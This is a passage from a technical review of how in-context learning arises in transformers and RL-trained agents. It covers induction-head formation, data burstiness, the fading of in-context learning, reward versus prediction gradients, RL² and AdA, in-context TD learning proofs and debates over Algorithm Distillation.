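To find the cause of the jump, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the circuit. From the first training step, they overwrote certain activations with the values a working circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest. Supplying only the previous-token attention pattern changed little. Supplying everything the first layer does shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When the network had only the copying left to learn, its loss fell smoothly from the start, and it fell almost as smoothly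 when only the matching was left. They conclude that the jump comes from the network learning three subcircuits together: the previous-token head, the matching and the copying.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which the output is a product of learned quantities. In its simplest form, the output is $abc$, the target is 1, and gradient descent on half the squared error changes $a$ at the rate

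$$\dot a = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001, so $a$ hardly changes, and neither do $b$ and $c$. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is $1 - a$, so $a$ starts moving toward its target immediately. Each part is therefore easy to learn once the others are in place.

More character classes delayed the jump by slowing the formation of the matching subcircuit, and more labels delayed it by slowing the formation of the copying subcircuit.

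### The order in which the parts form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the sequence mathematically. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights start at zero, training only ever moves the weights along 19 directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, just three of the 19 grew large. These are the strength of the previous-token attention ($\alpha$), of the match in the second layer ($\beta$) and of the copying to the output ($\gamma$). For a context of $N$ labelled items, the times at which they emerge are

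$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that, for large $N$, doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the time.

The circuit thus forms in the reverse of the order in which it runs. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of the context. The correct label makes up $1/N$ of that average, so the model can lower its loss slightly by sending the average to the output, and $\gamma$ grows. Attending to the correct label in the second layer then lowers the loss further. The second layer has a weak signal for finding that label, because the untrained first layer leaves a trace of each item at the position of its label. This signal also has size $1/N$, so the two factors make the gradient on $\beta$ proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has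 grown, the gradient on the previous-token head is strong, and the head forms quickly.

This fits the 50% plateau in the Omniglot experiment, because a model that had learned only to copy an average of the context would split its guesses evenly between the two labels. But the timing proof makes the strong assumptions that only the three parameters can learn, the matching item is always last in the list, and the loss is squared error rather than cross-entropy.

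In a follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a wider class of tasks, including chains of several lookups. They found that when several in-context circuits could solve a task, the random initial weights determined which one formed. So even a single training signal is not guaranteed to produce the textbook circuit.

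### Several circuits in turn

The jump is less simple when the context does not contain the answer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) gave a small transformer three tasks, each assigning different labels to the same 64 classes of item. A prompt showed four labelled items from one task and then a new item to label. The model had to memorise all three assignments and use the examples to work out which one applied.

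With one attention head per layer, the model improved in three steps, with a different circuit at each:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item attends to itself | The new item attends to itself | The new item only |
| About 75% | The new item attends to the labels | The new item attends to itself | The new item and the labels |
| 100% | Each label attends to its own item | The new item attends to the labels | The complete examples |

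It may seem odd that labels without their items help at all. Suppose there are only two tasks, every item has its own label, and the tasks never agree. The new item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to some other item there, so the answer must be the other candidate. With $K$ classes and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model has to guess the rest of the time:

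$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32. When Minegishi and colleagues masked the small model's attention so that only this circuit could form, the model's accuracy closely matched the formula. The model's accuracy on few-shot prompts with shuffled labels also rose when the circuit formed, so the circuit could help explain why language models often do well on such prompts.

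With two heads per layer, one head specialised in the new item alone while the other learned to use the examples. Accuracy no longer rose in steps, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth reward curve would be poor evidence that no circuit had formed. The researchers found a similar arrangement in GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, where labels attend to their examples in early layers and the query attends to the labels in later ones. They measured only attention in GPT2-XL, so it is unclear how much the model relies on this arrangement.

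### Which data favour the context over memory

In the Omniglot experiment above, the model had to use the context because the labels kept changing. Ordinary text rarely requires this. A model can complete "The capital of France is" from memory, and memorising such facts, which researchers call in-weights learning, can lower its loss a great deal.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues built training data on which a model could either memorize labels or copy them from the context. Each sequence had eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by one for the model to label, and a character's label never changed during training. In "bursty" sequences, that last character had already appeared three times, so the model could copy its label. In the others, the context was random and usually no help. To measure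 in-context learning, they tested the trained model on characters it had never seen, labelled 0 or 1 at random.

Raising the share of bursty sequences or the number of classes, up to 12,800, produced more in-context learning and less memorising. In-context learning emerged only with both burstiness and a large number of classes. Burstiness makes the context useful, while a large number of classes makes each one rare and so slow to memorise. Other changes that made memorising harder also tended to help, such as giving a character several possible labels or showing it in 20 people's handwriting instead of as a single image.

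Most of these models either memorised classes or used the context, but not both. A model could do both if a few classes were common and most were rare, with frequency roughly proportional to 1/rank, as with words in many languages. It memorised the common classes and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size, which carry a running summary instead of attending to earlier positions, did not develop in-context learning on the same data.

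### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained their models for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying a label from the context would have been enough to solve the task. The same happened in models of different depths, and when word representations from a language model replaced the images.

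More classes and a moderate skew towards common ones postponed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the experiments ran. The researchers had no results for large language models, whose training text has the features that postpone the decline.

Later work by the same group, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), traced the decline to a change of circuit in a two-layer model. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorised which label belongs to each character and used this memory to find that label in the context and copy it. The second-layer heads still copied labels as they had for in-context learning, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. An experimenter who looked only for heads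 that copy the right label would miss that the model could no longer learn a new label from the context.

The two strategies also help each other. When the 2025 experiment used data that only in-context learning could solve, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. So in-context learning emerged more easily when another strategy was also available. In-context learning also persisted when the context contained the exact image to be labelled, which made copying as accurate as the hybrid strategy.

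*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains fading as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose a model sees balls drawn from one of 20 urns and has to predict the next colour. It could store the mix of colours in all 20 urns and work out which urn this is, or it could count how many balls of each colour have been drawn so far. Counting is simpler and works for any urn, so the model learns it first. Storing the mixes gives better predictions on the training data, so the model eventually switches to that. With more urns there is more to store, and doubling the number of urns more than doubles the time until the switch. The account has three fitted parameters and predicts the models' outputs very accurately throughout training without using their weights.

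*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the general strategy as a rough approximation of the memorising one, and concludes that a model passes through it on the way to a closer fit. In-context learning doesn't always fade, though. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) argues that it should fade when it ends up less accurate than memory, and reports a synthetic task on which it never faded. These accounts differ on the mechanism, but in all of them in-context learning lasts only while it is competitive at lowering the training loss.

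### What a reward supplies

Prediction and reward provide very different amounts of feedback to a model that is still guessing. As an illustration, take a single choice in which the model gives the correct token probability $p$. Cross-entropy training maximises $\log p$. If the correct token earns a reward of 1 and every other token earns 0, the expected reward is just $p$. The gradients on the correct token's logit $z$ are

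$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1 - p)$$

so the reward gradient is smaller by a factor of $p$:

| Equally likely options | Gradient under prediction | Gradient under reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1/4 |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 1/50,000 |

The same factor applies to every weight in the network because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. For this one choice, the reward gradient therefore points in the same direction as the prediction gradient but is smaller. Across many prompts, the reward gradient most strongly favours answers that the model already tends to give.

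Some optimisers rescale small gradients, so a small gradient alone might not matter much. Sampling is the bigger problem, because RL can reinforce only what the model tries, and $p$ is the chance that it tries the correct token. A quarter of attempts succeed with four actions, but only one in 50,000 succeeds with 50,000 tokens. The other attempts receive no reward and, in the simplest algorithm, leave the weights unchanged.

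Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models on reward, has a similar blind spot. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. If every answer fails or every answer succeeds, all the rewards equal the mean and the group gives no signal about how to do better. For a group of eight, this happens 92% of the time when the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, but only 6% of the time when it succeeds on 30%.

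Reward is often a better training signal than this comparison suggests. Many RL algorithms also train the agent to predict its future reward, which gives it an error to learn from at every step. Designers can also reward partial progress. And a pretrained language model is already far from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

### Two hypotheses about reinforcement learning

One hypothesis is that RL from scratch can build copying circuits in agents that have few actions and face varied tasks. With few actions, an untrained agent succeeds often enough to learn, and copying should be easier, as it was with fewer labels in the Omniglot experiment. Task variety has the same effect as Chan and colleagues' rare classes, because an agent that seldom sees the same maze twice gains little by memorising mazes.

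Such an agent has to collect the useful examples in its context, whereas the prediction models were given theirs. If it never pulls the right-hand lever, its context contains no information about that lever's reward. Training is therefore likely to have long plateaus, and the agent's in-context learning might fade if it trains for a long time on a small set of tasks. Ablating the heads that retrieve earlier steps would test the hypothesis.

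The other hypothesis is that RL on a language model mostly acts on circuits that already exist. After pretraining, the model can use these circuits to produce many correct answers often enough for sampling to find them. Reward should then strengthen the circuits or make the model use them more often. If so, the RL-trained model and the base model would have largely the same heads, with largely the same functions. A circuit would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the RL-trained model depended on it, the base model lacked it, and a similar amount of extra training on prediction did not produce it.

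Both hypotheses are compatible with the possibility that reward could build a new circuit in a language model. They concern how likely this is in a practical amount of training. The gradient $p(1-p)$ is tiny for an unlikely answer but not zero, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still learn from that success.

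## Agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch

Reward alone can produce in-context learning in agents that never trained on text. Two groups showed this in 2016 with small recurrent networks, and DeepMind did the same on a much larger scale in 2023 with a transformer. Researchers have worked out the mechanism in detail only for far simpler transformers, which estimate future reward but do not choose actions.

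### Reward for a whole task

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a hidden state that it updates at every step. The network's input includes what a learning algorithm would need: the current state $s_k$, the last action $a_{k-1}$, the reward it earned $r_{k-1}$, and a flag $d_{k-1}$ that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state $h_k$ then determines the probabilities of the next action:

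$$h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1}, s_k, a_{k-1}, r_{k-1}, d_{k-1}), \qquad a_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)$$

An episode is one run through an environment, such as one search of a maze. The network gets $n$ episodes of $T$ steps on the same task. Its hidden state carries over from each episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^k r_k\Big]$$

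where $M$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\rho$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all the episodes of a task, so a reward in the fifth episode can reinforce something the network did in the first. The formula has no term for exploration. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the need to explore is implicit in adding up reward over several episodes.

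To see how, suppose a machine has two levers. The left one always pays one coin. The right one pays three coins every time on a quarter of machines and nothing on the others. The agent gets ten pulls per machine, each of which counts as an episode, and there is no discounting. On average, a first pull of the right lever pays 0.75 coins, so an agent trained to maximise each pull separately would learn to avoid it and would collect 10 coins. An agent that tries the right lever once and then stays with the better lever collects

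$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 30 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot(0 + 9) = 14.25$$

Training on total reward therefore favours the initial gamble, but only because the hidden state persists between pulls. If it reset after every pull, the agent could not remember what the right lever had paid, and the best it could do would again be 10 coins.

### What the recurrent agents learned

Duan and colleagues tested their network on machines with random payout probabilities and compared it with algorithms that people had designed for this problem. UCB1 favours levers that it has tried less often. The Gittins index is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, although the experimenters had to approximate it. These are average total rewards over 1,000 machines:

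| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind the Gittins index on the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it then matched the index. So this kind of network could run a better algorithm than the one found by reinforcement learning. One would expect reinforcement learning to have this weakness, because it only reinforces what the agent happens to try.

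Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method and looked more closely at what the network had learned. With its weights frozen, their agent outperformed UCB on new two-lever machines but did worse than the Gittins index. When they withheld the reward from the network's input, the agent performed at chance, so it depended on its record of past rewards.

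The best demonstration of exploration in "Learning to reinforcement learn" used 11 levers and allowed five pulls. One lever paid five coins, and nine paid one coin each. The last lever paid at most one coin, but the exact amount revealed which lever paid five. The agent learned to pull this informative lever first and the five-coin lever from then on. The first pull pays only 0.55 coins on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten levers, but the strategy earns an average of $0.55 + 4 \cdot 5 = 20.55$ over the five pulls. Trying the other ten levers one by one, and staying with the five-coin lever if it turned up, would earn 11 on average.

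The algorithm an agent learns can also differ from the one that trained it. On machines whose payouts changed over time, the agent gave recent rewards more weight when the payouts were changing quickly. But the learned algorithm was tuned to its training tasks. Agents trained on pairs of levers whose payout probabilities always added up to one did worse on independent levers, presumably because they treated a bad result on one lever as evidence that the other was better.

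This specialisation raises the question of how much such agents learn at test time. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a hypothesis that early agents of this kind only identify which training task the current one resembles and act accordingly. That is enough for the three-coin machine, because there are only two kinds of machine and one pull of the right lever distinguishes them.

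One of the 2016 experiments is a partial exception. The agent saw two photographs, one of which always earned a reward and the other a penalty, and had up to ten chances to choose. When tested on photographs that had never appeared in training, a trained agent had to guess the first time, but picked the rewarded photograph from the second choice on. It learned from a single result which unfamiliar photograph earned the reward, though it had already learned in training that one of the two always does.

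None of these networks had attention, so they cannot have learned induction heads. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks failed to develop in-context learning on their labelled characters, but a lever problem is much less demanding on memory. A network can solve it by keeping a few running totals, whereas labelling a character requires finding one particular earlier item.

### AdA, a transformer trained on reward

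DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used the same kind of objective to train a transformer agent called AdA. AdA sees a simulated 3D world through first-person images and earns reward while a stated goal is satisfied. Rules that may be hidden from the agent determine what happens when objects meet. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts.

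With its weights frozen, AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks outside its training set. It kept improving over as many as 13 attempts, although it had at most six during training. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only for single attempts, so the improvement wasn't due to unusually weak first attempts. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects in its early attempts and later went straight to the pair that worked.

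The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Over repeated attempts, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as people's did. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, something that almost never came up in training.

A plain recurrent network of the same total size as the transformer did not adapt to these tasks, but it reached most of the transformer's performance once it could attend to its own stored activations. This is probably the best evidence that an RL-trained agent's in-context learning can depend on attention. But each network was trained separately, from a single random starting point, and the comparison doesn't identify which attention heads matter in the trained agent or what they compute.

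Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also adapted better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger model gained more from the bigger pool. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that in-context learning needs many rare classes.

AdA was trained on more than reward. The network also learned to predict upcoming rewards and values, and it imitated a smaller teacher during the first four billion of its 100 billion training steps. The teacher had itself trained from scratch by RL, so AdA's abilities still trace back to reward. But the experiment doesn't show that a sparse reward alone would have been enough to produce them.

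Later work has focused on making this training more stable. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues report that Grigsby and colleagues trained one transformer agent with several discount factors at once, and later found a way to train across tasks whose rewards differ widely in size. Cook and colleagues instead changed the agent's context at test time. They ran several generations of agents, each able to see the behaviour of the best agent from the previous generation, and got better results than with a single generation. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open problem why the newer agents generalise more widely than the recurrent ones did. They treat Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the actions in another agent's learning history, as a separate family.

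### Temporal-difference learning inside a forward pass

The inner algorithm is much clearer in a simpler setting, called policy evaluation. Here the way of acting is fixed, and the network only has to estimate each state's value, meaning the discounted reward that will follow from it. If a vector $\phi(s)$ describes state $s$, the estimate can be $w^\top\phi(s)$ for some vector $w$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts $w$ after each step from state $S_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ with reward $R_{t+1}$:

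$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(R_{t+1} + \gamma\, w^\top\phi(S_{t+1}) - w^\top\phi(S_t)\big)\,\phi(S_t)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the TD error. It compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the algorithm learns partly from its own estimates.

Suppose room A leads to room B without a reward, leaving B gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The correct values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Both estimates start at zero, and each pass through the data corrects the whole error. The first pass raises B to 1 but leaves A at zero, because B's estimate was still zero when the pass began. The second pass raises A to 0.9.

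Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that each layer of a transformer can perform one such pass. Their transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each position in the context holds one step of experience: the features $\phi_i$ of a state, those of the next state, and the reward. A final position holds the features $\phi_q$ of the state to evaluate. Let $\delta_i$ be a number stored at position $i$, which starts out as the reward, and $\hat v_q$ the estimated value, which starts at zero. With $n$ steps of experience, each layer computes

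$$\hat v_q \leftarrow \hat v_q + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j \delta_j\,(\phi_j\cdot\phi_q)$$

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j \delta_j\,\big(\phi_j\cdot(\gamma\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i)\big)$$

where both lines use the values of $\delta$ from before the layer. Both are attention operations with $\phi_j$ as the key and $\delta_j$ as the value. The first line uses the current errors to improve the estimate, and the second updates the errors to match. The network never has to store $w$ itself.

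For the two rooms, with $\alpha/n = 1$ and A as the state to evaluate, the numbers are:

| | Error at A | Error at B | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

News of the reward travels back one room per layer, just as it did with each pass of ordinary TD learning.

A construction like this shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The outer loop also used TD learning, applied to the network's own value estimates, and could change every entry of the weight matrices. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction, up to scaling. They report the same overall result with ordinary softmax attention. In-context TD did not emerge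 if every task had the same state features or the same transitions between states.

This meets the strictest standard for comparing circuits, because the algorithm can be read from the weights. But the network is very different from AdA. It never acts, so it can't miss a reward by failing to explore, and it gets an error to learn from at every step. Its training is therefore closer to prediction than RL usually is, although it predicts reward.

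The input format also puts a state, its successor and the reward together at each position, whereas an acting agent would receive them at different times and have to combine them. A previous-token head could do this, as with the regression construction, so such a head would be a natural place to look for a component shared with induction circuits. This construction also requires positions to read from later ones.

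### What the proofs cover

Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved less about training than their experiments suggest. They showed that once the weights of a one-layer network enter a certain set, the average training update keeps them there, but they didn't prove that training reaches the set. One layer is also a very easy case because the value estimates start at zero. The next state's value therefore contributes nothing to the first pass, and the network only has to combine immediate rewards.

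In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) extended the theory to many layers that share the same weights. They proved that the TD weights globally minimise the training loss as the number of layers goes to infinity. This loss is the size of the average training update, so the theorem means that training would tend to stay at these weights if it reached them. The proof assumes that the context lists every state along with the average features of its successors, information a real agent would rarely have.

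In the experiments, 30-layer networks learned the TD weights whether they were trained with TD learning or with Monte Carlo targets, which use the total reward that actually followed instead of an estimate. The networks therefore hadn't simply copied the training algorithm in their outer loop, which the proof can't show.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, replaced depth with repetition. Their network has one linear attention layer, which writes out a new estimate of $w$, appends it to the context and runs again. They proved that $k$ such steps can equal $k$ TD updates, and that the error after $k$ steps obeys a bound of the form

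$$\text{error}_k \le C\big(\lambda^k\,\text{error}_0 + \text{floor}(n)\big), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The first term shrinks with every step, but the second depends on $n$, the amount of experience in the context. More computation helps until the network has fully used that experience, and then only more experience can help. This proof uses an ordinary sampled trajectory instead of a list of all states. It still covers only linear attention and policy evaluation, and the "thoughts" are vectors, not sentences.

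Two other papers deal with choosing actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs linear attention blocks that run SARSA and actor-critic, two standard algorithms for improving a policy. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) constructs a two-layer network that runs Q-learning, which can learn a good policy from the record of a worse one. Softmax attention selects the best next action, and linear attention updates the values. Halving the softmax temperature makes the selection sharper but multiplies the worst-case number of training steps near the solution by about 32.

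But both papers trained their networks to match the updates of a teacher that already ran the algorithm. They show that attention can implement these algorithms and that training can find suitable weights when the correct updates are available. They don't show whether reward alone would lead to the same weights, and the proofs for RL-trained networks don't yet cover agents that act.

### Circuits in agents that act

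No known study measures induction heads in a transformer trained from scratch by RL, although one may exist. In the closest result, described by Moeini and colleagues, Zisman and colleagues hard-coded a form of induction head into a transformer that learned to imitate other agents' learning histories. They found that it then needed much less training data. Induction is evidently useful for in-context reinforcement learning, so RL training could plausibly produce such heads, but this result doesn't show that it does.

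*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the internals of another kind of RL-trained agent, a recurrent one called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. "Model-free" means the designers gave the agent no model of how its moves change the board and no search procedure.

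The study looks for concepts that a plan would need, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent might not use it, as with the grid that Arditi found in a language model. The study therefore also intervenes on the activations, including on levels with a shortcut for the agent or a box, to test whether changing the apparent plan changes the agent's moves. It concludes that the agent plans. It also relates the appearance of these representations during training to the agent's ability to refine its plans with extra computation at test time.

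The Sokoban agent is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a planning mechanism in a recurrent network, but planning isn't in-context learning. Sokoban's rules never change and the agent can see the whole board from the start, so extra thinking steps only give it more time to work on information it already has. To learn in context, an agent would have to discover something through its moves, such as a hidden rule, and use it to play better.

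## Learning from reward in models trained by prediction

Much of the research on in-context reinforcement learning (RL) trains transformers by prediction rather than by RL. The transformer learns to predict actions that some other process chose. Researchers then freeze its weights and test whether it improves from the rewards in its context. Studying such a model can show how attention handles a record of actions and rewards, but not which circuits RL produces, because the model wasn't trained to increase reward.

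### Predicting a learner's next action

Algorithm Distillation, a well-known method of this kind, starts with ordinary RL agents. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a separate agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained a single transformer to predict the agents' actions, with the loss

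$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that the agent on task $n$ took at step $t$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is its history up to then. This is the next-token loss applied only to actions, and rewards enter only as part of the history. The agents improve over time, so to predict the next action well, the transformer should have to work out how good the agent is now and what slightly better behaviour looks like. At test time, the transformer takes the actions itself, and its own results fill the context.

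In Dark Room, one of the test environments, the agent starts in the middle of a 9×9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. It gets a reward for reaching an invisible goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. The transformer learned to reach goals in new tasks with its weights frozen. It also improved in a version with an invisible key and door, and in a 3D water maze given as images. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. A control model trained only on expert episodes failed to learn in most settings.

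Decision-pretrained transformers, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learn from the right answer instead of from a learner. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, use this method and describe it in detail. The context is a set $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions from one task, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The model then receives a query state and has to predict the optimal action $a^*$:

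$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta\big(a^* \mid \mathcal{D},\, s_{\text{query}}\big)$$

The designers therefore need to know the optimal action for every training example, although the model has to manage without it at test time.

| Model | Context during training | What training increases |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | The agent's own actions and rewards | Total reward |
| Algorithm Distillation | Another agent's learning history | Probability of that agent's next action |
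| Decision-pretrained transformer | Transitions from an exploring policy | Probability of the optimal action |

Neither supervised method has to find good actions by trial and error. They may also produce a different inner algorithm than reinforcement learning does. Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with RL² on machines with ten levers. The odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time in training, and this was reversed at test. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned well on machines like those in training. On the reversed machines, the distilled transformer did nearly as well as its teacher, UCB, while RL² did worse.

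A likely reason is that UCB treats all levers alike, so preferring odd levers would not improve a model's imitation of it. An agent trained on total reward gets more reward if it tries the odd levers first. If so, the two models behaved differently because their training signals differed, even though they faced the same problem.

### Learning a task or recognising it

The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that Algorithm Distillation may have taught the transformer something much simpler than reinforcement learning. Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so one successful episode in the context reveals everything the model needs to learn. A model could do well by returning to where the last successful episode ended, and wandering if no episode has succeeded yet. The post's author suspects that the transformers learned roughly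 this rule, along with a tendency to play badly when the context looks like early training.

This would also explain why the control model failed. Expert episodes always end in success, so the control's training included no failures it could learn to respond to. The author guesses that the model picks a goal position from its training and keeps returning to it, whether or not it gets a reward.

Laskin and colleagues' learning curves rise gradually, which might seem to count against such a simple rule. But each curve is an average over 100 runs. As an illustration, suppose an agent that hasn't found the goal has a 5% chance of stumbling on it in each episode, and goes straight there ever after. The share of agents that have found the goal after $k$ episodes is

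$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 40% after ten episodes and 92% after fifty. The average rises smoothly even though each agent learns everything in a single episode.

Another of their experiments has the same problem. They filled the context with episodes from a partly trained agent, and the transformer improved on that agent's play until its own was nearly optimal. It reached that level faster when the agent was better. The simple rule predicts this too, because a better agent is more likely to have reached the goal in the episodes shown.

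The distilled transformer needed fewer steps to learn than its teachers, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how they recorded the data. In the Dark Room experiments, 100 copies of the teacher explored in parallel and shared what they learned, but each saved history followed only one copy, so it shows much faster progress than the teacher made per step of total experience. When the teacher was a single copy, they kept only every tenth episode, which had a similar effect.

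One reader of the post objected that the water maze is a fairly large environment with image observations. The author replied that its goal doesn't move between episodes either, so going back to the last successful position is still enough. Another reader thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed, because a model that predicts agents well should be able to imitate one that learns, whether or not this experiment showed it. The author said it would be strong evidence if a transformer trained on Dark Room could then learn a substantially different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

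The lever experiment is harder to explain as memory for a goal. If payouts are random, as they were in the original RL² experiments, one payout doesn't reveal the best lever, so the agent has to combine many results. However, machines that favoured even levers did appear in training, though rarely, and keeping a tally for each of ten levers is a modest form of learning.

### Building in the induction head

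Both a simple return-to-the-goal rule and a richer learning algorithm have to find relevant moments in the context. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives an Algorithm Distillation model a head that does this from the start. The head compares the last $n$ items with every earlier stretch of $n$ items and, where they match, retrieves what came next. With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary induction rule. An item can be a state alone or a state with the action and reward that led to it. Images rarely repeat exactly, so a separate network first converts each one into a 4×4 grid of codes, and the head counts a match only if all 16 codes agree.

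On a key-and-door task, Zisman and colleagues got near-optimal results with about 27 times less data than the original method. In one Dark Room experiment, a random search found a near-optimal version of their modified transformer after about 20 training configurations, compared with more than 400 for the standard transformer. Neither model generalised when the training data covered only ten goals.

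These savings could come from either learning or recognition, because an agent can return to a remembered goal by looking up what happened the last time it was in the same position.

### Stopping the teacher early

A student can learn from a teacher how to do the tasks or how to learn, and Steven Byrnes thinks research on Algorithm Distillation confuses the two. He compares learning how to do the tasks to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat a boss in a video game, then beating it in two tries with the same strategy. The player who watched improves much faster than the friend, but has only learned how to beat that boss.

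Byrnes proposes a test of whether a student has learned how to learn or has only learned the teacher's strategies. Researchers would train the student on data that stop well before the teacher has finished learning, then let it run for longer. If the student has learned how to learn, it should keep improving past the best play in its data, as the teacher would have done. Otherwise, it should level off near the point where the data stop.

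Laskin and colleagues' main experiments can't show whether a student can outperform its teachers, because their procedure trains each teacher until it reaches the optimal policy. The teachers' final performance was in fact slightly higher than the students'. The experiment with the partly trained agent doesn't test this either, because it shortened only the history in the context, and the student had already seen complete histories in training.

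A commenter offered Byrnes a possible counterexample, in which agents trained on a single control task with randomly scrambled observations and actions later learned other control tasks. The commenter first thought one graph showed a student outperforming its teacher's data. Byrnes suspected that the teacher had trained for longer than the graph showed. The commenter agreed, because the student's training histories skipped episodes and so must have covered a much longer stretch of the teacher's training. The commenter still thought the transfer to other tasks was probably real, but was less confident than before.

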